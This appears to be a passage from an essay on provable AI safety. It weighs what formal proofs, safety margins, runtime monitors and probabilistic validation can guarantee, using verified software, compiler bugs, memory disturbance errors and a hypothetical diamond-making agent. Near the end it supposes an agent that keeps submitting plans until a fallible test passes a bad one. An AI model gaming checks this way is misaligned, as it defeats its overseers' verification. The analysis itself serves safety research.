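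Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, the complicated rules by which the servers coordinate, though they looked for them specifically during more than eight months of work. They had found many such bugs in mature systems without proofs. They studied only three systems and may have missed some bugs, but the proofs seem to have worked where they applied, and the failures came from the parts around them.

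Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but this premise was false because its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. As a result, a client could see the reply to a request without seeing the request.

IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the program did so. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't include the requirement. Users who expected it would have had a valid proof of the wrong statement. The same could happen with the diamond agent if its builders made a small mistake in writing *P*.

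Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. They wrote a tool, Csmith, that generates random programs, each with only one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers, ran all the versions and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong instructions without warning.

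CompCert, one of the 11, has a machine-checked proof for much of its translation. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in the unverified code at its front end. They also found that its description of one type of processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The developers had assumed that the next program in the chain would catch numbers that were too large, and in this case it did.

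Partly in response to these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part. By early 2011, Csmith had run for about six years of processor time without finding a wrong translation in the version under development. In the middle stage, where a compiler makes a program faster, Csmith had found 49 bugs in GCC and 75 in LLVM, two widely used compilers, but none in CompCert.

Both studies give reason to trust proofs, but they also show that most of the remaining risk is in the premises. This is a bigger problem for the diamond agent than for programmers. A tester could read the interface code in the distributed systems, which was typically a few hundred lines, but the premises about carbon concern materials and equipment that nobody can inspect as completely.

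### Memory errors that break the digital model

Proofs about software usually assume that a computer's memory keeps what a program stores in it. In 2014, Kim and colleagues showed that this is false for many ordinary memory chips. A chip stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and heavy use of one row of cells can change bits in a nearby row that the program never accessed. *Retrospective* (Mutlu, 2023) looks back on the study, in which more than 80% of the tested memory modules had this weakness.

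The coarse state here is a list of 0s and 1s, and the microstate includes the charge in every cell. Engineers had treated the list as having closed dynamics, so that a bit changes only when a program changes it. But whether a bit changes also depends on electrical effects between neighbouring rows, which the list leaves out.

Manufacturers later added protection and claimed that their new chips were free of the problem, but Mutlu's group refuted the claim in 2020. By 2023, according to Mutlu, the problem had become much worse as cells shrank, and nobody had found a solution that was both efficient and completely secure.

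Engineers can't rule out failure by measuring how much disturbance each row can take and staying below that level, because the level changes unpredictably over time and might later fall below the lowest value they measured. Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2025) reported these changes in *Variable Read Disturbance*. They tested 164 chips and measured one row in each chip 100,000 times. The lowest value sometimes appeared only after tens of thousands of measurements, and in one case after 94,467. In a broader test of many rows, one row's highest value was 3.5 times its lowest.

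The same group tested 212 chips in a later study, *DiscoRD* (Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues, 2026). They measured every tested row once and took the lowest value. A safety margin of 21% below that value would have prevented every error they saw in 1,000 rounds of measurement.

They also built a statistical model of what happens without such a margin. With only simple error correction, the worst module would have an uncorrectable error about every 14,200 hours, or 19 months. They then added a memory check about every 65 hours and a large margin for any row that had already shown an error. This raised the average time between uncorrectable errors to 18.4 million hours, or about 2,100 years. But that figure is a prediction from a model based on the variation they happened to observe.

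### Can a proof be about the physical world?

Some researchers want to keep powerful AI systems safe by requiring proofs about their effects on the world. Sceptics object that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers can prove that a spacecraft's landing software is free of certain bugs, but not that the spacecraft will land. The sceptics add that biology is much harder, since nobody can model a human body well enough to prove that a new virus is harmless. They also argue that proofs about physical outcomes would be so commercially valuable that we should already see some if they were practical.

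Defenders reply that the physics of everyday matter is known to very high accuracy, and that each branch of engineering has dependable models. A proof also doesn't have to simulate every movement. For an ideal weight on a spring, conservation of energy is enough to prove a limit on how far it can move. And nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones with verification in mind.

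Omohundro (2024) sides with the defenders in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*. He writes that he has seen a lot of misunderstanding about how fundamental physics and experiments support engineering models, and he proposes a document to clear it up. Jobst Heitzig replied that one can only prove things about a formal model, and that since all models are wrong to some extent, it is unclear what the "guarantee" guarantees. Heitzig also doubts that probabilities are suitable for modelling human behaviour or unique large-scale events, and suggests planning for the worst case instead.

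For carbon, the defenders are probably right about the fundamental laws, since nobody expects new physics in a furnace. But nobody can calculate from those laws what a cubic centimetre of carbon will do, so the trusted model consists mostly of measured densities, rules about how furnaces behave and a list of what is in the box. That list could be wrong if someone left nickel in the furnace, even if the laws are right. Designing for verification is more useful here, because a proof about a sealed box of purified carbon needs far fewer premises than one about an open box.

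Heitzig is right that the guarantee applies only to a model, but so do the calculations behind any bridge. The proof is still useful after a failure, because builders who have written down all its premises know which assumptions to investigate.

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical, partly by proving that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. But this result is about the worst case, so the defenders' plan to build systems that are easy to verify could still work. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is more moderate. He supports formal verification as one approach among several but thinks many papers claim too much for it. The evidence from software fits his view fairly well.

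### Stating the premises and adding margins

Once every premise is written down, testers can check them. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that concentrates on the unverified code, the specification and the verification tools, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. They designed it after finding those bugs, so it might do less well on new ones. One of its methods is to damage a program deliberately and see whether it still passes verification. The builders of the diamond agent could similarly test the agent on plans they know will fail, such as pressing graphite and metal into a block. If the agent can prove that such a plan works, a premise is false or the specification is wrong.

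This can't reveal a premise that nobody has thought of. The limit missing from CompCert's description of a processor would have been easy to add, but somebody first had to notice it was missing.

A safety margin deals with small errors in quantities the agent already tracks. If the agent had required a density reading of 3.51, it would have rejected the solid it weighed in warm water. Margins also have drawbacks. The agent rejects more good diamonds, and in the 2025 memory study, a 10% margin slowed one protection method by 5.9% and a 50% margin slowed it by 45%.

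No margin on density can exclude the block of graphite and metal, because the block can have any density from 2.26 up to the density of the metal. A margin also needs a basis, and the memory measurements show that even a long series of tests may miss the worst case.

### Monitoring while the plan runs

The agent can also keep checking its premises during the plan and stop if one of them fails. If it reads the furnace temperature every minute instead of every hour, it will notice within a minute when the fault raises the temperature to 3000 K. By the earlier estimate, at most about 2% of the allowance for failed atoms will have been used by then, so the agent can still save the diamond if it can cool the furnace quickly.

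By the same estimate, the agent has only about three seconds at 4000 K before it uses up the whole allowance. A monitor therefore has to be faster than the fastest failure, and a safe action must still be available. Periodic checks work well for memory because error correction can repair a single wrong bit, as long as the check comes before a second error in the same small group of bits. Switching off the furnace does not make a similar repair, because graphite doesn't turn back into diamond when it cools.

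A monitor is also limited to what its instruments measure. If it records only density and temperature, it can miss metal inclusions just as the original test did.

### Testing whether the model fits

A more systematic approach is to estimate how likely the model is to be correct. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, do this for systems that act on uncertain estimates of positions, for example from camera images. Their method has three steps:

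1. Collect data in the original environment and use it to build an interval Markov decision process. With confidence 1 − α, the intervals contain the true probabilities.
2. Calculate the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow, 1 − β.
3. Collect data in the new environment, use Bayes' rule to update a belief about its true probabilities, and calculate the probability 1 − γ that they lie within the model's intervals.

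The result is a *nested guarantee*. With confidence 1 − γ, the system will succeed in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. If the belief in the third step is reasonable, the total probability of failure is at most γ + β. So even if a proof limits β to one in a billion, with a γ of 1% the upper bound on the total probability of failure is still about 1%.

In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. In the original environment, the model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%, and the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs of each of four tests. The validity test gave confidences between 65% and 78%. Peper and colleagues then tried ten environments in which the position estimates were systematically wrong. The success rate fell to between 2.5% and 51%, and the confidence was zero in all ten.

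This is a perfect separation, but the ten environments had large errors. Peper and colleagues left out environments with smaller errors because they couldn't clearly classify them as inside or outside the model. Builders are also most likely to overlook smaller errors.

Their overall confidence figure is the median over all the states in the model, so up to half of the states can have lower confidence. They chose the median because a few states with little data would otherwise lower the figure. The median is reasonable for detecting a changed environment, but it doesn't support the nested guarantee, since one badly modelled state can be enough to make a plan fail. Their theorem is for the most conservative version, which uses the state with the lowest confidence. Widening the intervals raises the confidence but lowers the guaranteed success rate.

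The method also needs a lot of data. The model for the simulated agent had 576 cells, and Peper and colleagues collected 200 position estimates in each. For carbon, a grid over density, temperature and pressure had a million cells. At 200 experiments per cell, the builders would need 200 million experiments for each action.

Searching also weakens the validity test, because the test uses data from ordinary operation and a search may choose a plan that leads to states that rarely appear in that data. Peper and colleagues suggest that future tests should concentrate on the states that matter most to the proof. The builders could also wait until the agent has chosen a plan, then try that plan on a small sample and examine the bonds directly.

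If a test can wrongly pass a bad plan, its users would have to limit the number of plans an agent can submit. Suppose the test passes a bad plan 1% of the time, and the agent submits a new plan whenever one is rejected. If the agent submits 500 bad plans and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is over 99%.
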